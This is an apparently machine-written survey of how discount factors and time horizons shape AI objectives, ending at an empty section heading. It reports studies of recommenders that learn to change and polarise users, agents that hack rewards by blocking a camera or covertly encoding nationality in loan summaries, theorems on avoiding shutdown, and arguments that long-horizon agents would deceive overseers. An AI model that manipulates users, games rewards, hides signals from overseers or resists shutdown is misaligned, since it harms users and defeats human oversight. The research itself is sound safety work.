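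Agents sometimes adopt the discount they are trained with. *GEM* (2025) describes training a small language model to guess a number from 1 to 50, with a reply of "higher" or "lower" after each guess. With a lower discount factor γ, the model finished in fewer turns, approaching the five or six needed when each guess halves the range. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to shorten a model's reasoning, by reducing the reward for a correct answer as the reasoning gets longer. In both cases discounting trained the model to finish its own task quickly, which is weak evidence that it would advise people to take less money sooner.

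### Cooperation at γ = 0

An agent with γ = 0 should ignore everything after the present step, which some researchers want for safety reasons. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a small test of whether such agents really do. At each step the agent either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and on its own previous one:

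| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the discount factor γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0 the agent should defect every time and earn −0.5 per step, although always cooperating would earn 0.

With an ordinary learning algorithm, that is what happened. The researchers then added population-based training, a method that engineers use to tune settings such as the learning rate:

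1. Many learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment and each with γ = 0.
2. After a fixed number of steps, an outer loop ranks them by their reward on the latest step.
3. It replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.
4. It randomly adjusts the learning rates, and training continues.

With large populations and frequent selection, the learners often came to cooperate, even though γ was still 0 and the rewards were the same.

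Krueger and colleagues found two mechanisms that can produce this. One is selection over a longer period. When they used a different outer loop, which maximised total reward over a set number of recent steps, cooperation appeared only if that number was greater than one. The other is correlation between a learner's current and past actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it earns 0, while a habitual defector earns −0.5. A cooperator that switches to defecting gets 0.5 once and −0.5 from then on. Ranking learners by a single step's reward can therefore still favour habitual cooperation.

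Correlation between a learner's past and present actions can lead it to cooperate even without an outer loop. In another experiment, a learner with γ = 0 kept a running average of what each action had earned, but couldn't observe its own previous action. It therefore credited cooperation with rewards that earlier cooperation had produced. When the researchers started it with an invented memory of defection earning −0.5 and placed it in the state that follows cooperation, it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. Without that start it always learned to defect, so this failure seems to be rare.

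None of these learners planned ahead. In the population experiments, a learner's whole policy was a single number, its probability of defecting, which cannot encode a forecast. A long revealed horizon therefore describes behaviour and needn't involve any concern for the future. I also hesitate to call this a case of agents escaping their objective.

The outer loop's ranking was in effect a second objective with a longer horizon, and anyone who checked only γ would have missed it. A company sets up something similar when it trains chatbots on immediate ratings and then releases whichever version keeps the most subscribers.

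The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets the benefit of its cooperation. This reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop, although with ten learners and selection at every step, cooperation still reached as much as 20 per cent. Context swapping didn't work in a simulated news service. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies diverged as their users changed, so the best recommendation in one was no longer the best in another.

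### Discount curves fitted to language models

Developers usually train language models with γ = 1, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), so γ is an unlikely reason for a model to prefer money now to money later. A more likely reason is that the model imitates human writing. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model explained why it switched to a later reward, and its explanation described how humans value such rewards. That fits imitation, though a model's explanation of a choice may not be its real cause.

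Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that each model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that amount is $2,000 at twelve months, money a year away has half the weight of money now. GPT-4o's weights fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with capability. The main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

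Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the larger models put considerable weight on the future, but we can't infer that from the shape of a discount curve. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per month gives a reward five years away 1.6 per cent of its full weight, while an exponential discounter with γ = 0.99 per month gives it 55 per cent.

Studies have reached opposite results on whether language models discount future rewards more steeply than people do. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than humans, over delays of up to 50 years. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave small Qwen models a standard 27-question test and found the reverse. The models' discount rate, k, was below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people, so $100 in 100 days was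 worth at least $67 to the models and about $43 to people. The two studies used different models, amounts and delays, so both could be right.

Some models may have no stable preference to measure. A longer wait should make the later reward less attractive, and a larger premium should make it more attractive. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several reasoning models, didn't choose this way. Researchers can still fit a value of k to such choices, but it would be a poor measure of how much the model discounts the future.

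Answers to questions about money are also hard to interpret. If a bank pays 5 per cent interest, even a perfectly patient person should take $1,000 now over $1,030 in a year. A model that recommends the $1,000 may therefore be accounting for interest rather than favouring Ann over Ben.

### How easily the answers change

Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model more impatient but an 8-billion-parameter one more patient. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, changed a larger Qwen model's answers without retraining it. They found a direction in its activations that separated short-term from long-term answers, then pushed the activations one way or the other while the model advised a user whether to take money now or later. The model normally recommended the later amount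 54.7 per cent of the time. The strongest push one way lowered this to 36.3 per cent, and the strongest push the other way raised it to 80.4 per cent.

The difference was largest when the wait was ten years. When pushed towards the short term, the model recommended taking the money now even if waiting would bring 100 times as much. When pushed towards the long term, it recommended waiting for less than 1.8 times as much, a return of about 6 per cent a year, which is fairly sensible. But the direction may represent more than patience, because long-term answers also tend to be more abstract. A moderate push towards the long term improved the model's travel plans, but the strongest push made them worse.

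Fine-tuning can also shift stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. They didn't test whether the model's time preferences changed.

Whether or not a model adopts the horizon of its objective, it may be unable to use a horizon it is given. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline. With a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. The 4-billion-parameter model still chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Of 30 models, only frontier ones such as GPT-5.4 and the Claude models chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time, and the smaller Claude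 models relied on a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines. A weak model can therefore look patient because it ignores the deadline.

### Greedy choices

An agent that keeps taking the best reward it has found so far may look short-sighted only because it has not explored. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested this with bandit tasks, which work like a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. They told Gemma 2 models, which are now old, to maximise total reward over 50 turns. With ten machines and written reasoning, the smallest model tried four machines on average and the two larger models tried 6.5. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 2.5.

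The researchers also asked the largest model to use a standard method that adds a bonus to each machine's average payout, with bigger bonuses for machines it has tried less. The model correctly worked out which machine to play 87 per cent of the time. In those cases, it played that machine only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it played the best of the machines it had already tried.

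Suppose one machine always pays 5, while an untried one has a 20 per cent chance of being a machine that always pays 10 and otherwise never pays. Trying it gives up 3 on average this turn and gains an average of 1 on each later turn, so it is worthwhile if more than three turns remain afterwards. In an endless game, it is worthwhile at any γ above 0.75. An agent that stays with the first machine might have a lower γ than that. It might instead be patient but think the chance is only 2 per cent, which would make trying the machine worthwhile only if more than 48 turns remained afterwards. Or it might never have considered what the other machine could pay.

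When Schmied and colleagues had the agents try every machine at the start, the largest model came close to the standard method's results. This shows the problem lay in exploration, but it doesn't rule out impatience. A completely myopic agent would also improve, because once it knows the payouts, the best machine for this turn is also the best for every later turn. A cleaner test of impatience would offer known rewards at different times.

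In training, an extra reward of 1 for each machine tried for the first time raised the share of machines tried from 50 to 70 per cent. Even a myopic learner would respond to that bonus, because it arrives immediately.

### Fishing from a shared lake

Failure to plan can look like impatience too. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish do not recover. The simulation lasts up to twelve months, and versions with a pasture and a river use the same arithmetic.

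If the agents empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20 tons. If each instead takes 10 tons a month and they empty the lake in the last month, each gets 130. The two plans are equally good at a monthly discount factor (γ) of 0.5, so an agent would prefer to empty the lake at once only if each month of delay cut the value of fish by more than half. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the instructions tell each agent to maximise its harvest over the long run.

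Most of the 15 models nevertheless destroyed the resource early, often in the first month. GPT-4o did best, lasting all twelve months in 53.3 per cent of runs. Piatti and colleagues then added a note to each agent's memory on how much the group could take before the stock would shrink. The note didn't change any reward, but average survival rose by four months, which suggests the agents had failed to foresee the collapse. In a separate test without discussion, no model chose a sustainable catch more than 30 per cent of the time, and the models that did better on this test also made the resource last longer.

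Distrust may have contributed, since even a patient agent should take what it can now if it expects the others to empty the lake. Agents that couldn't talk to one another overused the resource by 22 per cent more, which is consistent with both distrust and poor planning.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) ran a similar twelve-round game with four agents, and five of the six models with detailed results survived every run. Better models can't explain all of the improvement over earlier results, since GPT-4o was one of the five. The rules are also easier, because each agent gets a share of whatever the group leaves in the pool that round. Taking another $3 earns an agent 1 point but loses it 0.75 in the same round. In GovSim, an agent earns nothing from the fish it leaves until a later month.

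Borah also let one agent, the "king", move last and take as much as it liked. GPT-5's groups then collapsed in every run, after 3.8 rounds on average. In the surviving runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share, which is the behavior a twelve-round objective rewards. Because these kings had adopted their objective's horizon, anyone who needed the pool in round 13 would have been worse off.

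Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishery where each agent needs seven fish a round to survive. When fish were plentiful, every agent survived twelve rounds in 52.5 per cent of runs, and in 75 per cent when groups could pass binding laws. That difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed everyone, the rates were 0 per cent without binding laws and 2.5 per cent with them.

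Extended reasoning raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent with the same rules and needs, which again points to planning as a weakness. But in all eleven successful runs the group expelled at least one member, so better planning kept the fishery going for the remaining agents at the expense of those expelled.

### From answers to actions

When a model chooses between $1,000 now and a later sum, it receives no money and doesn't have to wait. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that most studies of models' preferences record choices without consequences. It made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, but didn't study time preferences. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) comes closer by testing how many minutes models given different personas will wait for a delayed reward, though the waiting is still simulated.

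*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that the way researchers ask also affects how far a model's stated preferences seem to differ from its behaviour. Rehm asked models to vote on a fixed law that would remove one agent, and changing a single sentence of the prompt moved support for their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. A discount rate from one questionnaire could depend just as much on the wording.

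These measurements are most useful for chatbots that give advice, because answering questions is also what those chatbots do in use. Advice to take $1,000 now instead of $100,000 in ten years will harm people who follow it, whatever caused the model to give it. For an agent that runs a business or allocates a service, the same answer is weak evidence of what it will do over several months.

The money questions also involve only one recipient, so they can't show how a model would choose between Ann and Ben. Researchers could test this by giving an agent a real task that affects both, keeping the size and certainty of their benefits fixed, and varying only Ben's delay and the announced end date. If the agent helps Ben when his benefit arrives a day before the end date but not when it arrives a day after, it has adopted the cut-off. If it treats him the same in both cases, its choice depends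 on something other than the cut-off.

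## How a longer horizon can give a system reasons to change its users

When an objective leaves out later outcomes, the natural remedy is to lengthen its horizon. This carries little risk of manipulation in a liver score, because a formula that ranks patients can't change what they want from life. But a longer horizon can reward a recommender system, which picks what people see on a video or news site, for changing what its users like.

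Suppose a site can show Ann item X or item Y each time she visits. X produces 1 unit of engagement per visit. Y produces 0.8 units on the first visit, but it shifts her taste, so it produces 1.5 on every later visit.

| Visits counted | X | Y | Y if Ann's taste stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 14.3 | 8 |

X wins if the objective counts one visit, and Y wins if it counts two or more. In an endless series, Y wins at any γ above 2/7, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 1.4 visits. Y wins only because it changes Ann's taste, and it would lose at every horizon if her taste stayed the same.

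The numbers don't show whether this is bad for her. Y might be difficult music that she comes to love, or videos that leave her angry and unable to stop watching.

### Eight ways to judge a changing person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. An ordinary decision problem has states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their model adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects her judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change θ as well as the outside world. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Ann's case is ambiguous because her original taste favours X and her shifted taste favours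 Y.

The designer therefore has to decide which version of the person scores each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which the table applies to Ann's ten visits. The table assumes that X is always worth 1 to her and that her taste wouldn't change if the site showed her nothing.

| Objective | Whose taste scores each visit | Choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ann's at that visit | Y | Rewards making people easier to please |
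| Final reward | Ann's after the last visit | Y | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Ann's before the first visit | X | Can lock in her present views |
| Natural shifts | The taste she would have had without the system | X | Gives up on helping her improve on it |
| Constrained real-time | Ann's at that visit, with any influence on her taste forbidden | X | May allow little except doing nothing |
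| Myopic | Ann's at that visit, with no later visits counted | X | Less capable, and can still influence her |
| Privileged | One that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to decide what is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every taste she could have, none of which may be worse off than with no system | Either | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's taste at that moment. Carroll and colleagues illustrate how such a system can have reason to change its user with one that can expose a man to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. The total is zero after two steps and +100 after three, so converting him is worthwhile at any horizon longer than two steps.

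Scoring everything by his initial preferences would protect him, but only if the designer measured them before he became a believer. Otherwise the system would keep him a believer, and would convert him back if he changed his mind. This objective can even push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though that life scores −10 per step by his new preferences.

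ParetoUD requires that each of a person's possible selves do at least as well as with no system, so that none is harmed. In the conspiracy example, only doing nothing meets this requirement. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. That is a strong argument against using any single objective everywhere, but a weaker one against using it where people's possible selves mostly agree, as they probably would about a spelling tutor.

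Extending the horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since a system can't learn a twenty-step campaign of persuasion from ten-step episodes. It also leaves more time for the gains from influence to add up. Carroll and colleagues prove that, under the real-time objective, influence becomes optimal at some long enough horizon if the person's average reward could be higher after the change than without it. Their proof covers cases with two possible reward functions, predictable effects and a change that can't be undone. If changing Ann's taste lost 100 units of reward and then gained only 0.01 per visit, the gains would outweigh the loss after 10,000 visits.

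### Recommenders in simulation

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues varied both the horizon and the objective of recommenders serving simulated users, whose preferences drifted towards whatever the site made easy to satisfy. They trained two recommenders on engagement alone, one with a short horizon and one with a long one. They trained two others to give equal weight to engagement, to how well recommendations suited users' initial preferences, and to how well they suited the "natural" preferences users would have developed if the site had recommended items at random.

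| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only, short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Engagement only, long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three measures, short horizon | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| All three measures, long horizon | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

When the objective counted only engagement, the longer horizon raised engagement by 31 per cent and left users slightly worse than nothing, judged by their initial preferences. When the objective counted all three measures, the longer horizon served those preferences much better than the short one did. So the horizon explains the harm only in combination with an objective that ignores what users originally wanted. The better result meant about 30 per cent less engagement than the long-horizon recommender could have had, and a company that depends on advertising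 may not want to give that up.

These numbers don't measure how often real recommenders manipulate people, because the simulation was designed to reward changing users. The last two recommenders also had an advantage on the preference measures because they were trained on them. A random recommender is a strange standard for how users would develop naturally, since a user who became interested in politics because of one good article could count as manipulated.

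*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) proposes a test for this kind of influence. The test compares the real system with the same system trained in a world where recommendations have no effect on users' preferences. If their recommendations differ in any situation, the real system is exploiting what the paper calls user tampering. By this test, showing Ann Y is tampering, and so is a language course setting a hard text because it will change what the student can enjoy next month. The test therefore detects influence but doesn't show whether it is harmful.

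They also trained a system to make 30 recommendations per user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news sources. Articles from the opposing side made simulated users more likely to click on articles from their own side, an effect based on studies of social media. The system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning a user's leanings. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles for the next quarter of the session and mostly left-wing articles for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users and didn't try to polarise centrist users, whom it couldn't affect.

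A strongly left-wing user started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Showing her seven or eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones therefore lost the system about two clicks. If those articles raised her chance of clicking on a left-wing article from 40 per cent to 75, the simulation's maximum, the system would gain about five clicks over the last 15 articles. A system that counted only the next click would have had no reason to show her the right-wing articles.

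A much cruder policy recommended ten articles at random and then kept recommending from the most successful source. It earned similar rewards, though its random phase would have polarised some users by accident. Tampering therefore gained the trained system very little, yet it learned to tamper each time the researchers retrained it. A company that compared only the two systems' total clicks would have had no reason to notice the tampering.

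### The approval of a self the system made

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper describes a woman who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, finds it easier to soothe her worries about her health. She ends up eating fast food regularly and is truly satisfied, though this would have horrified her earlier self.

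A user's later self may be the better judge of a change, because she lives with the result and may know things her earlier self didn't. Many people who resisted learning to read music, for example, are glad that someone made them practise. But her approval is good evidence that the change helped her only if she could have disapproved. A system that searches for whatever change will end in approval will get it whether or not the change was good for her.

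Ann and Ben both existed before anyone chose between them. But when the system changes Ann's taste, it decides which later self will exist, and then counts that self's satisfaction in favour of having created her. Once Ann likes Y, that is a reason to show it to her, but not necessarily a reason to have changed her taste. An objective that adds up satisfaction at each moment can't distinguish a reason to satisfy her taste from a reason to change it.

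One practical answer is to ask people beforehand which changes they want. Someone who finds opera dull may still wish she liked it, and a site that helped her come to like it would serve both her present and her later self. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such wishes only indirectly. Asking works less well for changes that a person can't imagine until they have happened.

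If the fast food gives her heart disease at sixty, that will be bad for her whatever she has come to enjoy, so we can also see what is wrong with it without deciding which self has authority. An objective that counted her health over her whole life would favour the healthy meals. A longer horizon could therefore solve the problem in her case, if the objective measured something other than satisfaction.

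### Why Google showed fewer advertisements

A longer horizon can also help users when the objective is commercial. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured whether people learn to ignore search ads. Google showed two fixed groups different ads, usually for about three months, and then showed both groups the same ones. Any difference in clicks in this last period had to come from what people had learned earlier. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that this learning depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, including the pages the ads led to.

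The effects were strong on phones, and Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business.

For example, a page with four advertisements might get 12 clicks per hundred searches for three months and then 9, as people learn to ignore them, while a page with two gets a steady 10. Four advertisements would do much better in a three-month test, but two would do slightly better over a year, with an average of 10 clicks against 9.75.

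Google was still trying to make money and still counting behaviour it had influenced. Users benefited because bad advertisements changed them in a way that reduced Google's clicks. Clickbait is similar because it attracts attention today but erodes trust later. According to Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

A longer horizon therefore protects users only from harms that drive them away. Some people in Kirk and colleagues' study came to want a chatbot more while liking it less, and their return visits would raise a count of visits over any number of months. A company could still help them by using Google's method to detect dependence. After a trial, the company could give both groups the same product and check whether one group had become more dependent, instead of counting the extra visits as a success.

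### Long horizons and power

Influence over users is one way for a system to raise its later rewards. Another is to stop people from switching it off. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

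V*(s) is the best return available from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. The multiplier keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a robot can enter a corridor or let people switch it off. The corridor leads to three rooms, and the robot can stay in any of them forever. Each place, including the "off" state, gets a random reward from the same distribution. At γ = 0 the robot compares only "off" with the corridor, so "off" is best half the time. At γ = 1 only the place where it ends up matters, so "off" is best a quarter of the time, and with 99 rooms it would be best 1 per cent of the time.

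Turner and colleagues prove a general version without assuming random rewards. Whenever a reward function makes "off" the best place to end up, swapping the rewards for "off" and a room gives another function that makes that room best. With several rooms, more of the rearranged functions make staying on better than shutting down. An agent that maximises average reward will therefore avoid shutdown under most reward functions, even though it isn't rewarded for surviving.

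The theorem about shutdown applies at γ = 1. An action that gains power at γ = 1 also does so at any γ close enough to 1, but Turner and colleagues leave open whether it is usually the best action there. They only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. The theorems also describe perfect policies, but trained systems are rarely perfect, and designers don't pick rewards at random.

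A short horizon isn't complete protection either. Under stricter conditions, keeping options open is favoured at every discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests greedy agents may gather short-term power.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that agents which plan over long periods have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. They think tests are unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable agents, because an agent that recognised a test could behave well until it was over. They propose that governments forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

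A regulator would find it hard to tell which agents these are. The discount factor γ isn't enough to identify them, since Krueger and colleagues' learners came to cooperate across steps even at γ = 0. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously, which a regulator could at least observe. Regulating by either measure would still let institutions consider the distant future. NICE's formula, for example, counts decades of health, but it takes no actions itself, and a committee uses it to compare treatments.

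### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep training short-sighted without making the agent useless. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, and it works like this:

1. The agent takes one action.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another AI model, judges how useful the action seems for the future, without seeing what it leads to.
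3. The agent's reward is the immediate reward plus this approval.
4. Training makes actions with a high combined reward more likely. Rewards from later steps don't count towards the action.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a plan that needs at least two steps and that its designers would not want. For example, a recommender might first polarise a user and then exploit the polarisation to get a high reward. Under MONA, the recommender would have to be rewarded for the polarising step itself, and an overseer who saw no good reason to show someone articles she dislikes wouldn't approve that step.

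Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its code did better on independent tests it had not seen.

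In another, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone. It described a Welsh teacher's tiny margin of income over expenses as a sign of low debt. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that the same margin left her very little to live on. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

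The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the task once it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could push in two boxes and earn the reward twice. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera, while the one-step agent pushed in a single box as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task. Even when the approval was very noisy, there was a horizon at which the agent did the task without learning to block the camera.

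The approval must not depend on what actually happens. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions that a fixed copy of the loan model later made, the trained model again learned to pass on the nationality. Hindsight ratings did work better than immediate ones in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, but the chatbot's lies there couldn't change the simulated product, whereas the loan model could steer the decision that determined its approval. Hindsight is therefore safer than foresight unless the agent can tamper with the outcome being judged.

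MONA doesn't help with bad behaviour that takes only one step. A chatbot can still flatter a user in a single reply, and an agent can still mislead the overseer about the action it is taking now. The size of a step matters, because an agent that writes a whole business plan as one action can hide a lot in it. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer follow. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose misbehaviour they thought developers could usually detect and correct.

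### The overseer's horizon

Under MONA, an agent looks ahead only as far as its overseer does. An overseer who considers only Ann's engagement over ten visits would expect Y to gain 0.5 more than X on each of the nine later visits, so she would give Y an approval of 4.5. Y's reward would then be 5.3, compared with 1 for X, and the site would change Ann's taste just as a long-horizon recommender would. An overseer who thought the change was bad for Ann would give Y no approval, and the site would choose X because its reward of 1 is higher than Y's 0.8. MONA keeps the system from discovering ways to change users that the overseer hasn't thought of, but it doesn't prevent changes the overseer wants.

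The same is true of late benefits. Ben's 15 units at step 20 don't count in the training itself, so he depends on an overseer who foresees them and cares about them. If her employer judges her every quarter, she may not, and changing γ would no longer help Ben.

MONA would also miss some good plans. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, since no human overseer would have approved it. In medicine, the patients who lost out would be those whom a strange-looking treatment would have helped years later. They would be hard to identify, so an overseer would probably hear far less about them than about the harms she failed to prevent.

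An overseer can extend her foresight by asking a research team or a prediction market, but traders in a prediction market bet on what will happen, not on whether it should. In the loan experiment, a trader who noticed the hidden nationality would predict a high reward without explaining why, and the overseer would approve the summary.

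## Serving people who discount the future differently

Every objective described so far applies one discount factor to everyone it serves, but people who share a household, a company or a country are often not equally patient, and they can have good reasons to differ. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) cites an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50 per cent longer than he will, which gives her more reason to save. A system that manages the couple's money has two principals with different discount factors. If it adds up what each of them wants, it may repeatedly abandon its own plans.

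### Work and play

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with γ = 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, with γ = 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted totals:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
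| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Always play | 1.00 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Seen from today, a day of play tomorrow is worth 0.25 and a day of work 0.27, so work is slightly better. But if the agent repeats the calculation tomorrow, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so it plays. It does this every day and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

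Suppose the agent is a household robot that can spend each day either entertaining Ann, whose γ is 0.5, or repairing the house for Ben, whose γ is 0.9. Ann and Ben would each rank the plans the same way tomorrow as today, but the robot's ranking is inconsistent because it adds their values together afresh each day. Every day it plans to start Ben's repairs the next day, but it never does, so Ann gets all of its time.

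### Why no single discount factor works

Pitis asks whether any way of combining two people's preferences avoids this, and sets four conditions:

- Expected utility: each person's preferences, and the combined ones, obey the standard axioms for choosing between gambles, so a numerical value can represent them.
- Dynamic consistency: today's ranking of tomorrow's plans matches the ranking tomorrow.
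- Pareto indifference: if everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the combined ranking.
- Technical conditions: the method works for any set of individual preferences, and each person's preferences can affect the result.

The first two are close to the axioms that Pitis proposed for a single agent in 2019. Another background assumption is that rewards are Markovian, meaning that each depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. For example, the reward for a cup of coffee isn't Markovian if Ann values her fourth cup of the day less than her first and the robot's record of the present state doesn't include how many she has had.

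Pitis proves that no method with Markovian rewards can meet all four conditions when discount factors differ. The proof starts from a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi. Given expected utility and Pareto indifference, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the individual values, with fixed weights w_A for Ann and w_B for Ben.

Now take two plans that begin with the same action and differ only from the next step on. Let a be how much better the first plan is for Ann, measured at the next step, and b the same for Ben. Discounting each person's difference and then adding gives today's combined difference as

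w_A γ_A a + w_B γ_B b

Dynamic consistency also requires today's difference to equal tomorrow's combined difference multiplied by some combined discount factor γ:

γ (w_A a + w_B b)

These must be equal for every pair of plans. If Ben is indifferent between two plans, b = 0, so γ must equal Ann's 0.5. If Ann is indifferent between two plans, a = 0, so γ must equal Ben's 0.9. γ can't equal both, and a compromise such as 0.7 would equal neither.

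### Which condition to give up

Expected utility requires a common scale for Ann's and Ben's benefits. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) face the same problem in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, where an agent has to balance several moral theories, each of which may have its own discount factor. A theory with smaller units produces larger numbers and gets undue weight. Even "equal weights" is ambiguous when people discount differently. A reward of 1 every day forever has a discounted total of 2 for Ann and 10 for Ben. If the designer rescales the rewards so that both totals are 1, the best plan changes from one day of play to four.

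Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. If Ann discounts steeply because she expects the robot to break down soon, she and Ben disagree about a fact, and the robot can use the best available estimate for both. Pitis suggests that an "objective" time preference would remove the conflict but doesn't say what that preference would be. Correcting the forecasts would help only with the part of the difference in discounting that comes from beliefs about risk.

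Pareto indifference rules out caring about equality. Suppose one coin toss gives Ann and Ben either 10 units each or nothing, while another gives 10 units to one of them and nothing to the other. If they care only about themselves, both are indifferent between the tosses, because each has an even chance of 10 units either way. The robot must then be indifferent too, although many people would prefer the first toss because it never leaves one person with everything. Dropping the condition would allow this preference, but it wouldn't determine how the robot should discount.

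The technical conditions are harder to reject. If Ann's preferences never affected the result, the robot could use Ben's discount factor and be consistent, but Ben would be a dictator. Ruling out unusual preferences in advance doesn't help much, because the conflict arises for any two people with different discount factors unless the robot has very few options.

### Groups that reverse their choices

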